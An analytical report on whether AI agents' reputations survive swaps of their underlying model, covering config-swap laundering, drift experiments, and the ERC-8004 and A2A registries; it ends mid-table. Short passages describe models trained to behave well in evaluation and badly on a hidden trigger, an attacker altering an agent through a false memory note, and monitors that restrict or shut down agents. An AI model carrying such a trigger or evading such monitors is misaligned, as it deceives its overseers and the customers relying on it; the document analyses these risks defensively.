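Behavioural continuity is therefore the more important condition, and only evidence can show whether a model swap breaks it. Hu and colleagues write as if every update measurably changed behaviour, but Kang and Hsu's mixed results suggest that some swaps preserve continuity.

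Hu and colleagues use the term "config-swap laundering" for secretly changing an agent's model, instructions or tools while keeping its name and good reputation. An operator that secretly installs a cheaper model to save $0.40 a task is doing this. It is the reverse of what Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call whitewashing, in which a user with a poor reputation takes a new name and carries on as before. Making new accounts expensive discourages whitewashing but does not stop config-swap laundering.

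Under two existing standards, the operator of the bookkeeping agent could replace its model without changing anything customers see. Ethereum's ERC-8004 ties an agent's reputation to a wallet address. Google's A2A protocol, which agents use to find and message one another, relies on descriptions that operators write and hides the agent's inner workings by design.

Hu and colleagues also count providers' unannounced updates as config-swap laundering, although an operator who doesn't know about an update isn't hiding anything.

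### The comparison with dissociative identity disorder

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have had to decide who is responsible for an act committed in one of those states. Hu and colleagues describe three approaches: holding each state responsible separately, treating the states as symptoms, and holding the whole person responsible because there is only one body. Courts have not settled on any of them.

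Hu and colleagues use these cases to show how heavily the law relies on continuity of memory, character and body. They expect agents to be even harder cases, because agents lack all three. They stress that they are comparing problems of accountability, not anyone's experience.

The cases show that blame is difficult without continuity. But they concern responsibility for a past act, while a customer choosing a bookkeeper wants to know whether next month's returns will be done correctly. An agent's operator also chose to replace its model and can answer for that choice, whereas nobody makes such a choice for a person with the disorder. The case against reputation for agents doesn't depend on this comparison, and the comparison gives no reason to distrust people with the disorder.

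### Binding, monitoring and intervention

Hu and colleagues propose three mechanisms in place of reputation. The first is configuration binding, which cryptographically ties an agent's identifier to its model, instructions, tools and memory. If the bookkeeping agent's operator changed any of these, the system would automatically re-evaluate the agent and reset its reputation. The second is live monitoring, in which software compares the agent's actions with what its operator declared it would do and looks for sudden changes in its behavior. The third is automatic intervention. If the agent tried to pay an unknown account, the software could restrict it, isolate it or shut it down without waiting for a customer to complain.

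Hu and colleagues admit that they haven't solved what they call the granularity problem in configuration binding. The bookkeeping agent adds to its notes during almost every job. If each new note reset its reputation, its record would never cover more than a job or two. But if the binding ignored memory, an attacker could change the agent's behaviour with a false note and leave its reputation untouched. A sensible compromise would be to reset the record when the model, instructions or tools change, and to log changes to memory separately so someone can inspect them.

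Monitoring is also better at enforcing rules than at checking judgement. Software can stop the agent from filing a return without the owner's approval, but it can't reliably tell whether a payment to the builder was for a repair or an investment. If it could, the shop would have little need for the agent. An owner choosing between two closely monitored agents still wants to know which makes fewer mistakes.

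Hu and colleagues want constraints that make reputation unnecessary. Such constraints may be achievable for theft but not for ordinary errors. Their own proposal to reset an agent's reputation after a change assumes the agent had a reputation worth resetting.

### Prediction without punishment

The argument that AI agents cannot hold a reputation is much stronger against reputation as a punishment than against reputation as a prediction. If a marketplace ties a bookkeeping agent's record to one configuration and resets it after any important change, the record shows how that configuration has performed. It can predict future work as long as the jobs stay similar and the results are reported honestly, even if the agent doesn't fear bad reviews or learn from them.

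Some of the features that make an agent hard to punish also make it easier to measure. A fixed model snapshot doesn't become careless after many good ratings, as a person might. Copies also produce evidence faster, since fifty operators each running the same configuration on twenty jobs a week would complete a thousand jobs in one week, while a single operator would need fifty weeks. Those results wouldn't cover each operator's own notes, though, and a flaw in the shared model could affect customers of all fifty.

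Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish trust, which involves expectations about someone's commitments, from reliance, which requires only regular behaviour. They think agents cannot have a reputation for trustworthiness, but say only that changes to an agent's parts and memory "degrade" a reputation for reliability. They attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of AI agents, to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. Configuration binding is meant to provide that stability, but it wouldn't remove attackers.

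An agent can behave inconsistently even when its configuration is fixed. Research cited for this view found that models drifted from their trained persona about seven times faster in therapy-style and philosophical conversations. An agent that mostly reads bank statements is probably less exposed to this drift than a companion app, but its record should come from the kind of conversations its customers have with it.

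Deception is a more serious problem. Researchers have trained models that behave well during evaluation and badly when they encounter a particular trigger. If the trigger appears in one job out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in a thousand jobs, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the agent has no such trigger. But the re-evaluation that Hu and colleagues propose could miss the trigger too. Shop owners can reasonably use the agent's record to judge its everyday bookkeeping and rely on hard limits to prevent a disastrous payment.

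### What the two theorems prove

Hu and colleagues also rely on two mathematical results about identities that are easy to replace, and in places they overstate both. They write that cooperation "collapses" when new names are free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that most cooperation can survive, though newcomers are worse off.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Players sometimes make mistakes, and anyone can take a new name for free.

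If names were fixed, the players could sustain an average payoff of 1, which means full cooperation. With free names, when the population is large and mistakes are rare, the best average they can sustain is:

1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, this comes to about 0.95. Cooperation survives because newcomers have to "pay their dues", which means established players sometimes cheat them and they cooperate anyway. In this example, an established player has to cheat in about 58% of meetings with newcomers. Anyone else who cheats gains 1 but must then start again under a new name, and the dues cancel the gain on average.

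Newcomers to an agent marketplace might have to charge less for their first jobs or wait longer for payment. Hu and colleagues describe this result accurately elsewhere in their paper, but they also suggest that punishing newcomers would destroy the market, which overstates a real but much smaller loss of about 5%.

An important limit of the model is that the stakes are the same in every meeting. Hu and colleagues warn of "speed washing", in which an agent completes many tiny jobs within hours to earn a good rating, then cheats on one large job. The gain from cheating could easily exceed any dues. A deposit that rises with the value of the job would be a better defence than a rating. Friedman and Resnick also show that full cooperation becomes possible again if a trusted body issues each person only one lasting name per marketplace. The body can do this without revealing who holds the name.

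The other theorem concerns sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake identities that praise one another. Hu and colleagues say at one point that no sybil-proof reputation function can exist for agents. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves only that no *symmetric* one exists. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a reputation is symmetric if relabelling the participants doesn't change it. It therefore depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who gave them. An attacker can exploit this by building a fake copy of the whole marketplace, in which the copy of the best agent must score as well as the original.

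Rules that start from someone the customer already trusts can avoid this. One such rule, maximum flow, passes trust from the customer to the agent through chains of parties, and each link can carry only as much trust as the work one party has done for the other. Fake identities can create strong links among themselves, but trust can reach them only through the links that honest parties have given the attacker.

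*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) confirms that no fake identity can outscore its creator under maximum flow. It adds that an attacker can still profit from having many fakes. If the attacker's own record is good enough to win a $100 job, fifty fakes might each win one too. Sybil attacks therefore remain a serious problem, but the theorem doesn't rule out every useful reputation system.

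Friedman and Resnick's theorem is about a player who changes names, and Cheng and Friedman's is about a player with many names. Neither is about model swaps, as in config-swap laundering, where a different model starts doing the work under the same name. Friedman and Resnick also say they treat reputation as a motive for good conduct, not as a signal of skill, so their result can't show that an agent's record fails to predict its work.

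### Companies, operators and better models

An obvious objection to Hu and colleagues is that companies have no bodies either, yet they have reputations. They answer that a company's reputation ultimately affects people: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This is a good answer, but it undermines their wider claim, because the bookkeeping agent's operator also has something to lose.

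Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's ordinary commercial services, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents. The person nominally in charge may then take the blame for decisions she barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case, nobody is in charge, because other agents created the agent or its owner abandoned it. They think the world is moving in this direction, which is why proposals such as the algorithmic corporation are designed to guarantee a responsible owner.

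This is a problem for long chains of agents, but a much smaller one for most model swaps, where an operator can usually answer for the new model. A marketplace can also refuse to list agents that have no responsible operator, or require a deposit from them. Ownerless agents are a poor reason to ignore the records of all the others. Hu and colleagues are right, though, that an agent's score shouldn't excuse its operator from responsibility.

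They also argue that safer and more stable models would not solve the problem. Better training may steady an agent's persona, they say, but the agent would still be easy to copy, and its parts and memory could still be replaced or detached. They conclude that good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration and not to the lasting agent. That is correct, but if a configuration can be reliable, customers can benefit from a record of its reliability.

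Models that keep learning after deployment would not solve this problem. A model that changed its weights in response to bad reviews might be easier to discipline, but its behaviour would also keep moving away from what earned its earlier ratings, so its reputation could become less useful for predicting how it will behave.

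## Whether an agent behaves the same after its model is replaced

A configuration that has done a thousand jobs well deserves a good record, but replacing its model creates a new configuration. The old record is still a useful guide only if the new model, given the same notes and rules, behaves much like the old one. Researchers can test this by changing only the model.

Even an unchanged agent doesn't do the same thing every time, because models generate text partly at random. Testers therefore run the old configuration twice to measure how much the results vary, and count only a larger change as behavioural drift.

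Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also found that the same version gave a different answer only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

### The same persona and memory on three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave one agent's persona and memory to GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three models whose weights anyone can download. The persona described an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions when the assistant had resisted pressure to cut corners, including one when a manager asked it to skip a verification step.

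The agent was then given 96 multiple-choice problems about following rules at work. There were 12 scenarios, each set in a different regulated field, and each had eight versions. The versions combined four pressure conditions (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule didn't apply) with two kinds of instruction (the rules alone, or the rules plus an explicit order to follow them).

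In each run, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in the scenario, received a scripted challenge to its choice, and decided again. A separate model judged whether the final decision followed the rules.

Each model worked through the 96 problems five times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs across all models. The first set-up, the baseline, included the persona and memory. The second, the reload, repeated the baseline in a fresh session to measure ordinary variation. The third removed the persona and memory, and the fourth added a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity had not.

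In the baseline, the agent complied in 97.1% of runs on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM.

| Comparison | Difference in compliance (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and GLM | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| DeepSeek and GLM | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |
| Gemma, reloaded | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| GLM, reloaded | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| DeepSeek, reloaded | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |

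Reloading the same model made no significant difference, but two of the three swaps did. All the models usually complied, but the agent broke the rules in 2.9% of runs on Gemma and 6.2% on GLM, a gap of 3.3 points. An operator who moved the agent from Gemma to GLM would more than double its violations in cases like these, even if its persona and memory stayed the same.

This is good evidence against automatically carrying over a full record. By Reznik's formula, a thousand results earned on Gemma should count as only about 42 once the agent runs on GLM. Much more of the record would survive a move from DeepSeek to GLM, where the gap is 0.7 points and a thousand results would count as about 530.

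However, two models may behave differently even when the measured difference between them isn't significant. The interval for DeepSeek and GLM extends to 3.5 points, more than the measured gap between Gemma and GLM. If the true gap were 3.5 points, the thousand results would count as about 55.

To show that two models are alike, an operator has to decide how large a difference would matter and then gather enough evidence to rule it out. If each model fails about 5% of the time, ruling out a gap of one percentage point takes roughly 2,600 independent jobs per model at the usual 5% significance level, even if their results turn out exactly equal. Running both models on the same jobs reduces the number if they tend to make the same mistakes. Most operators of small agents will never have that much evidence, so they can usually say only that they found no large difference.

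The two significant results are also less certain than they look, because Kang and colleagues didn't correct for making several comparisons. That raises the chance that a pair appears to differ only by luck. A standard correction for three comparisons would widen the intervals by about a fifth. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek would then no longer be significant, and the one between Gemma and GLM would be only barely significant.

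### What the persona and memory contributed

Removing the persona and memory files reduced Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points (interval 3.3 to 8.7), but made almost no difference to DeepSeek (1.2 points) or GLM (−0.2 points). Gemma had the lowest compliance of the three without the files and the highest with them. The files raised Gemma's compliance most, by 10 points, when somebody argued that a rule didn't apply, though that figure comes from only 120 runs per set-up.

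The view that an agent is its name, memory and instructions gets support from one model out of three. The operator's files considerably shaped the agent's conduct on Gemma, but on DeepSeek and GLM the agent would have made nearly the same decisions without them. For those two models, a general persona and a few stories about past integrity added little. This doesn't mean they ignored their instructions, since every set-up included the rules for each scenario.

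Adding a note about the change of infrastructure didn't significantly alter compliance on any model, so an operator can't count on fixing drift by telling the new model to carry on as before.

Asking the agent about its principles doesn't reveal drift either. In every run, including those without a persona, the judge gave the agent's stated commitment to the rules at least four points out of five. The baseline averages were between 4.90 and 4.98. A shop owner who asked the bookkeeping agent whether it would still refuse to file without her approval would probably get a firm yes with any of these models, so she couldn't tell from the answer which model was most likely to give in. A more specific question might have separated the models better, but Kang and colleagues didn't try one.

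Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, found a related gap between what agents say and what they do in three closed models, whose weights are private. They created 16 fictional identities, each with a name, lineage, mission and values, and installed each one on GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. They then gave every agent 32 tests. Some asked for facts, such as the name of the identity just before it in its lineage. Others had the agent choose among several lawful actions, to check whether it picked the one that fitted its declared values.

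GPT-6 Astra graded the answers. The 16 identities came in two sets of eight, one fully synthetic and one based loosely on historical figures.

| Score given by GPT-6 Astra | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the identity, synthetic set | 75.9% | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Recalling the identity, historical set | 79.9% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| Acting on the identity, synthetic set | 56.2% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
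| Acting on the identity, historical set | 65.6% | 55.7% | 83.3% |

The models differed by at most about six points in recalling an identity, but by 23 to 28 points in acting on it. An agent moved from Sol to Terra might recite its values nearly as well as before but follow them less often.

Agents often left facts about themselves out of their self-descriptions even when they could retrieve them. All 48 agents named their direct predecessor when asked for it, but only one mentioned it when asked to describe itself and where it came from in four sentences. In a follow-up on Luna with eight identities, seven of the eight descriptions included the agent's name, its predecessor and how it addresses its collaborator when the question asked for those details, but none did when the question was vaguer. A customer who asks an agent to introduce itself may therefore get an incomplete answer even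 if the identity file is intact.

These results are weaker evidence about swaps than those of Kang and colleagues. Zhao and Zhao compared separate agents rather than moving one between models, and they took only one answer per test. Scores also depended on the grader. On the synthetic set, Claude Opus 5's average score was 12.5 points lower than Astra's. The results are still a good reason to test what an agent does after a swap instead of checking that its identity file has loaded.

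Drift in real work could be larger or smaller than in Kang and colleagues' test, which used multiple-choice problems. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers can't assume an agent will act the way its model answers questions, because an agent receives much larger and more complex input and interacts with its surroundings. A bookkeeping agent, for example, has to notice in the middle of a long job that a rule applies, without being given a list of options.

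The agent's memory was also artificial. Kang and colleagues wrote three tidy recollections and gave the same text to every model. In a working agent, whichever model is running at the time usually writes the notes, and they may suit that model better than its successor.

### Notes written by the old model

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model could answer questions from memory that another had written. They invented 48 histories of events and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could find them only in the memory. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small and open-weight.

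Two kinds of memory depended on the model that wrote them. In one, the model summarised the history in free-form notes, and in the other it filled in fixed fields such as a project's deadline. Each model answered from its own memory and from the other model's. Grouping the results by the direction of the swap shows what a customer would experience.

| Memory | Swap | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy if the new model had written the memory |
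|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama to Qwen | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen to Llama | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Fixed-form records | Llama to Qwen | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-form records | Qwen to Llama | 98.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Given the complete history, Qwen answered 91% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 71%. Yet moving an agent with free-form notes from Llama to Qwen made it slightly worse, because Qwen had to use Llama's notes and couldn't recover facts missing from them. In a preliminary check, Llama's notes had kept only 64.5% of the facts needed for the answers, while Qwen's had kept 85.6%.

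When records had a fixed form, it hardly mattered which model had written them. Goyal and Ray reasonably conclude that this kind of memory transfers reliably between models. But accuracy still rose or fell by 14 points when the model was swapped, because one model was better than the other at using the same records. An agent can therefore keep its memory through a swap and still get much worse at its job.

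These results slightly support the view that the agent keeps its record. They show that memory can outlast a model if the operator stores it in a suitable form, which any meaningful continuity requires. But they are not evidence that the quality of the agent's work will also carry over.

The effect of inheriting another model's notes also depended on the direction of the change. Qwen lost 13 points and Llama gained 10, so the average effect was close to zero. As a result, Goyal and Ray's planned test found no average loss, and another of their tests found no bigger loss with notes than with records. An operator who relied on the average would not foresee a loss for its own agent.

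An operator can sometimes repair bad notes by rewriting them with the original history. Qwen then reached at least 90% of what it could achieve with its own notes in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never reached that level, because it ran out of space for its output. Rewriting the notes without the history never brought the new model to that level. The bookkeeping agent's operator would be wise to keep the original statements and correspondence as well as the agent's notes, if the shops' privacy allows it.

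Fixed forms won't solve everything. Goyal and Ray designed theirs around the facts that the questions would ask for, which made good results much easier to get. A form with a field for a shop's quarterly rent might have no place for the fact that the owner pays her brother in cash and calls it "materials".

### Upgrades within one model family

Fan and colleagues' audit of four open model lines suggests that an operator can't safely assume that moving to the same company's next release will change an agent less than switching companies would. The average shift of 8 points came from this audit, and they estimate that sampling noise alone would have produced an average of only 2.2 points.

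Their audit covered eight upgrades and five tests, giving 40 changes in score. The 47.5% figure is the share of those changes that were for the worse (19 of 40), not the share of upgrades that produced worse models. Every upgrade lowered at least one score, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise. All but one also raised at least one score; the move from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 lowered all five.

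| Test | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| Social bias in answers to questions | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Recognising toxic text | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| Choosing between stereotyped sentences | 50.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% |
| Judging which requests to refuse | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% |

Higher scores are better. Truthfulness fell so steeply that the test itself may be partly responsible, since Fan and colleagues cut off every answer after 64 tokens and read the chosen letter from what was left. They also used small models and mostly non-standard tests, and gave the models no persona, memory or tools.

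The audit is therefore decent evidence for one part of the case for resets, that a test result should no longer count once the tested release is replaced, but it is poor evidence of how much a bookkeeping agent would change between two current commercial models.

### Equal scores and different mistakes

Two models can have the same average accuracy and still treat individual customers differently. Suppose the old model books 95 of 100 test invoices correctly, and its five mistakes are on invoices from a builder. The new model also books 95 correctly, but its five mistakes are on invoices from a caterer. Replacing the model then changes the outcome for ten invoices, even though the average stays the same.

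The five new mistakes on the caterer's invoices are negative flips. They may do more harm than the old ones, because the shop owner had learned to double-check the builder's invoices but has never had a reason to check the caterer's.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of such changes. If *g*₁(*x*) is the outcome that the old version chooses for a request *x*, and *g*₂(*x*) is the outcome that the new version chooses, then drift is the probability that the two differ:

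*D* = P(*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*))

The outcomes are broad, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a human or authorising an action. If the old model asked the owner about four payments in a hundred and the new one asked about none but otherwise acted the same way, *D* would be 4%. But if both models booked all 100 invoices, *D* would be zero, even if they booked ten of them differently. *RADE* therefore recommends also checking whether the answers are right.

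Flips also weaken the best evidence that a swap can leave behaviour unchanged. In Kang and colleagues' baseline, the agent broke the rules in 5.5% of runs on DeepSeek and 6.2% on GLM. The two models could have differed in as few as about 0.7% of cases, if the violations occurred on the same problems, or as many as 11.7%, if they never overlapped. The compliance rates alone aren't enough to tell where in that range the true figure falls. Some flips would also occur between two runs of the same model, so a fair test has to subtract those.

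Sheng and Lu counted negative flips in upgrades that raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. Retesting only the jobs that the old model found hard would save an operator money, and it would have worked fairly well on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, where most flips occurred on questions the old model had been unsure about. But on one of the study's two sets of programming problems, the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance for most of the upgrades. An operator who retests only the hard jobs will therefore miss some that the old model found easy but the new one gets wrong.

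This evidence supports the compromise more than the other positions. The new models still solved most of the problems their predecessors had solved, so throwing away the whole record would waste information. But an unchanged average isn't enough to justify keeping an agent's full record.

### Closed models and agents that use tools

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small open models answering questions, while most commercial agents run on large closed models and use tools. Some research from 2026 covers large closed models, tool use, or both.

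In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) compared two closed models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on the same posts from nine online forums. Another user had challenged each post, and the model had to decide whether to reply. Overall, the models' rates of declining to reply differed by 27.9 percentage points. The difference was 50.3 points in a forum for idle thoughts and 3.3 points in one about building computers.

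Declining to reply isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures don't show that either model was worse. But a bookkeeping agent makes a similar choice when it decides whether to question an odd payment or let it pass. If an upgrade changed that tendency by 28 points, the owner would notice the agent questioning far more or far fewer payments. The same upgrade had almost no effect in one forum and a large effect in the other, which is also a good reason to weight an agent's record separately for each kind of work.

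Zhang and colleagues also found a 25-point gap between two versions of Claude Opus, this time in the computer-building forum. That result is much less useful here because they attributed most of the gap to the harness and instructions, the estimate for one version was uncertain by 15 points either way, and the gap almost vanished on another site.

A closed model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the model behind an agent changed in this way, customers would need new evidence about the agent even though its operator had changed nothing.

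For agents that use tools, the broadest evidence comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 logs of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. For each log they measured 318 features, such as how often the agent made a plan or used polite words. They then statistically removed the effects of the task and the harness, and looked for features that stayed stable for one model across tasks and distinguished it from other models.

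Seventy-nine features passed, including a group about planning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that stated their next step at almost every turn, while GPT-5.1 tended to plan once, if at all, and then run a long series of commands. Models' answers to personality questionnaires barely correlated with how they acted, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that stated commitment is a poor guide to compliance.

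This gives modest support to the claim behind resets that an agent's habits come partly from its model and will change with it. A feature could pass even if the model accounted for only a tenth of the variation left after the adjustments, so most of that variation could still come from differences between runs of the same model. Of the features that described wording, 45% passed, compared with 15% of those that described actions, so after a swap a shop owner may notice a new tone in the agent's messages more readily than a new way of doing the books. Zhao and colleagues also compared logs from different agents rather than replacing the model inside one agent, so they couldn't measure the effect of a single swap.

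A swap can break an agent for reasons unrelated to the new model's judgement. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups that run their own agents, reports that adding a second model from the same family required no changes to the harness, but adding one from outside it did. The software serving the new model had inserted stray characters into about 3% of the tool names in the model's instructions, and the model responded with faulty tool calls. An operator can fix a fault like this in the harness, so such failures in the first days after a swap shouldn't count against the new model for long.

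A better model doesn't guarantee a better agent, either. *MuninAI* cites results from AstaBench, a benchmark for research agents, in which a frontier model brought modest gains to a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse. Developers had tuned the specialised agents' pipelines to a particular model. The bookkeeping agent is specialised too, and its operator may have spent months adjusting its instructions to the old model's quirks. A marketplace therefore shouldn't accept the new model's published scores, however good, in place of tests of the agent itself.

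## How a model change is recorded, and whether an unrecorded one can be detected

A marketplace can ask for new tests after a model swap only if somebody reports the swap or the marketplace can detect it. The public descriptions of agents rarely help, because most contain a "version" field that doesn't refer to the model.

### What "version" means

An agent that uses the A2A protocol publishes an agent card, a short file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, skills, capabilities, input and output formats, and the addresses where other software can reach it. It may also name the organisation that offers the agent and include a digital signature.

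Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "version" as the version of the agent. Each address has a separate protocol version. In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent version is 1.0.0 and the protocol version is 1.0, so a reader could confuse the two.

A2A's agent cards have no standard field for the model. Storyteq, a company that documents these cards for developers, warns them not to expect one. The omission follows from A2A's policy of hiding an agent's inner workings, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "opaque execution". An operator may still mention the model in the card's description, but doesn't have to.

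The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Under its June 2025 revision, an MCP server provides its name, software version and protocol version, and lists the tools it offers. This information has no standard field for the agent's model, which makes sense because the server is usually a tool, such as accounting software, that works the same way whichever model calls it.

Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering and rating agents, an agent's registration file contains its name, description, picture, services, other registrations and supported methods of establishing trust. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software kit for the standard, adds fields for whether the agent is active and whether it accepts a certain type of automatic payment. The "version" beside each service is again a protocol version. In an example from Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the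 MCP service has the version "2025-06-18", which is the date of an MCP revision, not of the last change to the agent.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent called Tally moves from GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Its records might look like this:

| Record | Before the swap | After the swap | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Tally | Tally | No change |
| Agent version | 2.4.0 | 2.4.0 | No change |
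| A2A protocol version | 1.0 | 1.0 | No change |
| Skills | Bank reconciliation, sales tax | Bank reconciliation, sales tax | No change |
| ERC-8004 number | 4127 | 4127 | No change |
| Ratings | 1,000, averaging 98 | 1,000, averaging 98 | No change |
| Model in the operator's settings | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Nothing, before or after |

A careful operator might raise the agent's version number to 2.5.0. Customers would then know that something had changed, but not whether it was a new model or a corrected typo.

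*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and link the operator, the service address, the "model or software version", the wallet's powers, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The "or" means a record could list only the operator's software version, which can stay the same while the model changes.

### What a rating on Ethereum attaches to

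*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard first published as a draft in August 2025, defines registries for agents' identity and reputation that have run on Ethereum since January 2026. An operator who registers an agent receives a numbered digital token, which the operator can sell or transfer. Each rating records that number, the customer's wallet address, a score and up to two tags. It can also include the address of the service and a link to a longer review. Quicknode, which runs a search site for these registries, publishes a list of fields that includes none for the model.

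This reputation is tied to the agent's number, although Hu and colleagues describe it as tied to a wallet address. The ratings therefore stay with the agent when the operator replaces its model and when the token passes to a new owner.

Editing the registration file doesn't affect the ratings either. If the operator points the token to a new file, the blockchain records the change, and Quicknode's *FAQ* notes that the old file's address stays in the log. But an operator who keeps the file on an ordinary website can rewrite it without changing its address, and the blockchain records nothing. This can't happen on IPFS, a file-sharing network, because it derives each file's address from the file's contents.

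*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the registries on three blockchains. On Base, 27% of agents kept their file at an ordinary secure web address and 5% used IPFS. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% stored the whole file on the blockchain, so any edit leaves a trace. Even a perfect history of these files won't reveal a model swap if the files never mentioned the model.

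In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, an AI developer pointed out that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 makes the model part of the agent's signature, although agents can behave very differently on different models. Another participant replied that if a service depends on a particular model, somebody should verify the model by running the job again or by attestation, a signed statement of which code ran. Otherwise, customers can rely on reputation. But reputation is little help after an undisclosed model change because, as Singh notes in *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), past feedback describes the agent as it was at the time.

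Later in the thread on *ERC-8004*, a participant suggested that each validation should cover who authorised the action, which agent took it, what code ran, and the inputs and outputs. Another agreed that existing proposals could supply most of this, but not proof of which model ran. The first participant also warned against treating a fingerprint of an agent's description as proof of what ran.

The standard's designers planned a Validation Registry for such evidence. An operator would ask a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator would reply with a score from 0 to 100 and a link to its evidence. Singh reports that, as of September 2026, the developers had withdrawn this registry for rework and it wasn't part of the official deployment. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated. Quicknode's FAQ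 presents all three registries as live, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on any main network up to 13 May. Chain.Love, which maintains a copy of the software for another blockchain, warns that this part of the standard is still changing.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other two registries are large, with 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 active networks on 3 August 2026. Most of the identities probably don't belong to working agents. Xiong and colleagues had found 173,473 identities on three networks by mid-May, and only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. The later count has fewer identities on Base than the earlier one, so the methods must differ, and the two counts can't be used to measure how fast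 the registries grew.

Many of the ratings are also poor evidence. Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings on Base because the reviewers' wallets had been funded from shared sources. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, but faking a rating there cost only about a quarter of a cent, and one extra top rating could typically lift an agent's average above 90. Naming the model in each rating would not make fake ratings more informative.

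Customers who rate honestly could put the model's name in one of the two tags. The registry can calculate an average for a chosen tag, so a marketplace could get a separate score for each model without any change to the standard. Customers would need to know which model did the job, and they would all have to spell its name the same way. Xiong and colleagues found that tags are used inconsistently, with even "review" applied to scales of both 0 to 5 and 0 to 100.

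### The name that comes back with an answer

The operator knows more than its customers because a provider's API usually includes a model name in each response. If the operator requests an alias, the response can include the name of the snapshot that produced it, so an operator who saves both names can see when the provider points the alias to a newer snapshot.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, records the model that the software requested in the field gen_ai.request.model and the model named in the response in gen_ai.response.model. A difference between the two can show that a provider has forwarded requests from a retired model to its successor, or that a router has used a cheaper fallback.

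Routing even a small share of calls to a fallback model can affect most of an agent's jobs. Suppose a bookkeeping job takes thirty model calls and 5% of all calls go to the fallback. If those calls are spread at random, 79% of jobs will use the fallback at least once. The share is lower if the fallback calls come in bursts, for instance after the operator reaches a usage limit. In either case, a record that names one model per job may be wrong, so the operator has to log which model handled each call.

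The model name in these logs comes from the response and is only the provider's claim. It can stay the same when the provider updates the model. A reseller between the operator and the provider could also insert a false name. The operator keeps the log, so a customer who asks to see it has to trust that nobody has edited it.

### Where to record the model

An operator willing to disclose its model can do so in several places.

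| Place | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name | Everyone notices the change, and each version has its own record | Every swap resets the agent's reputation |
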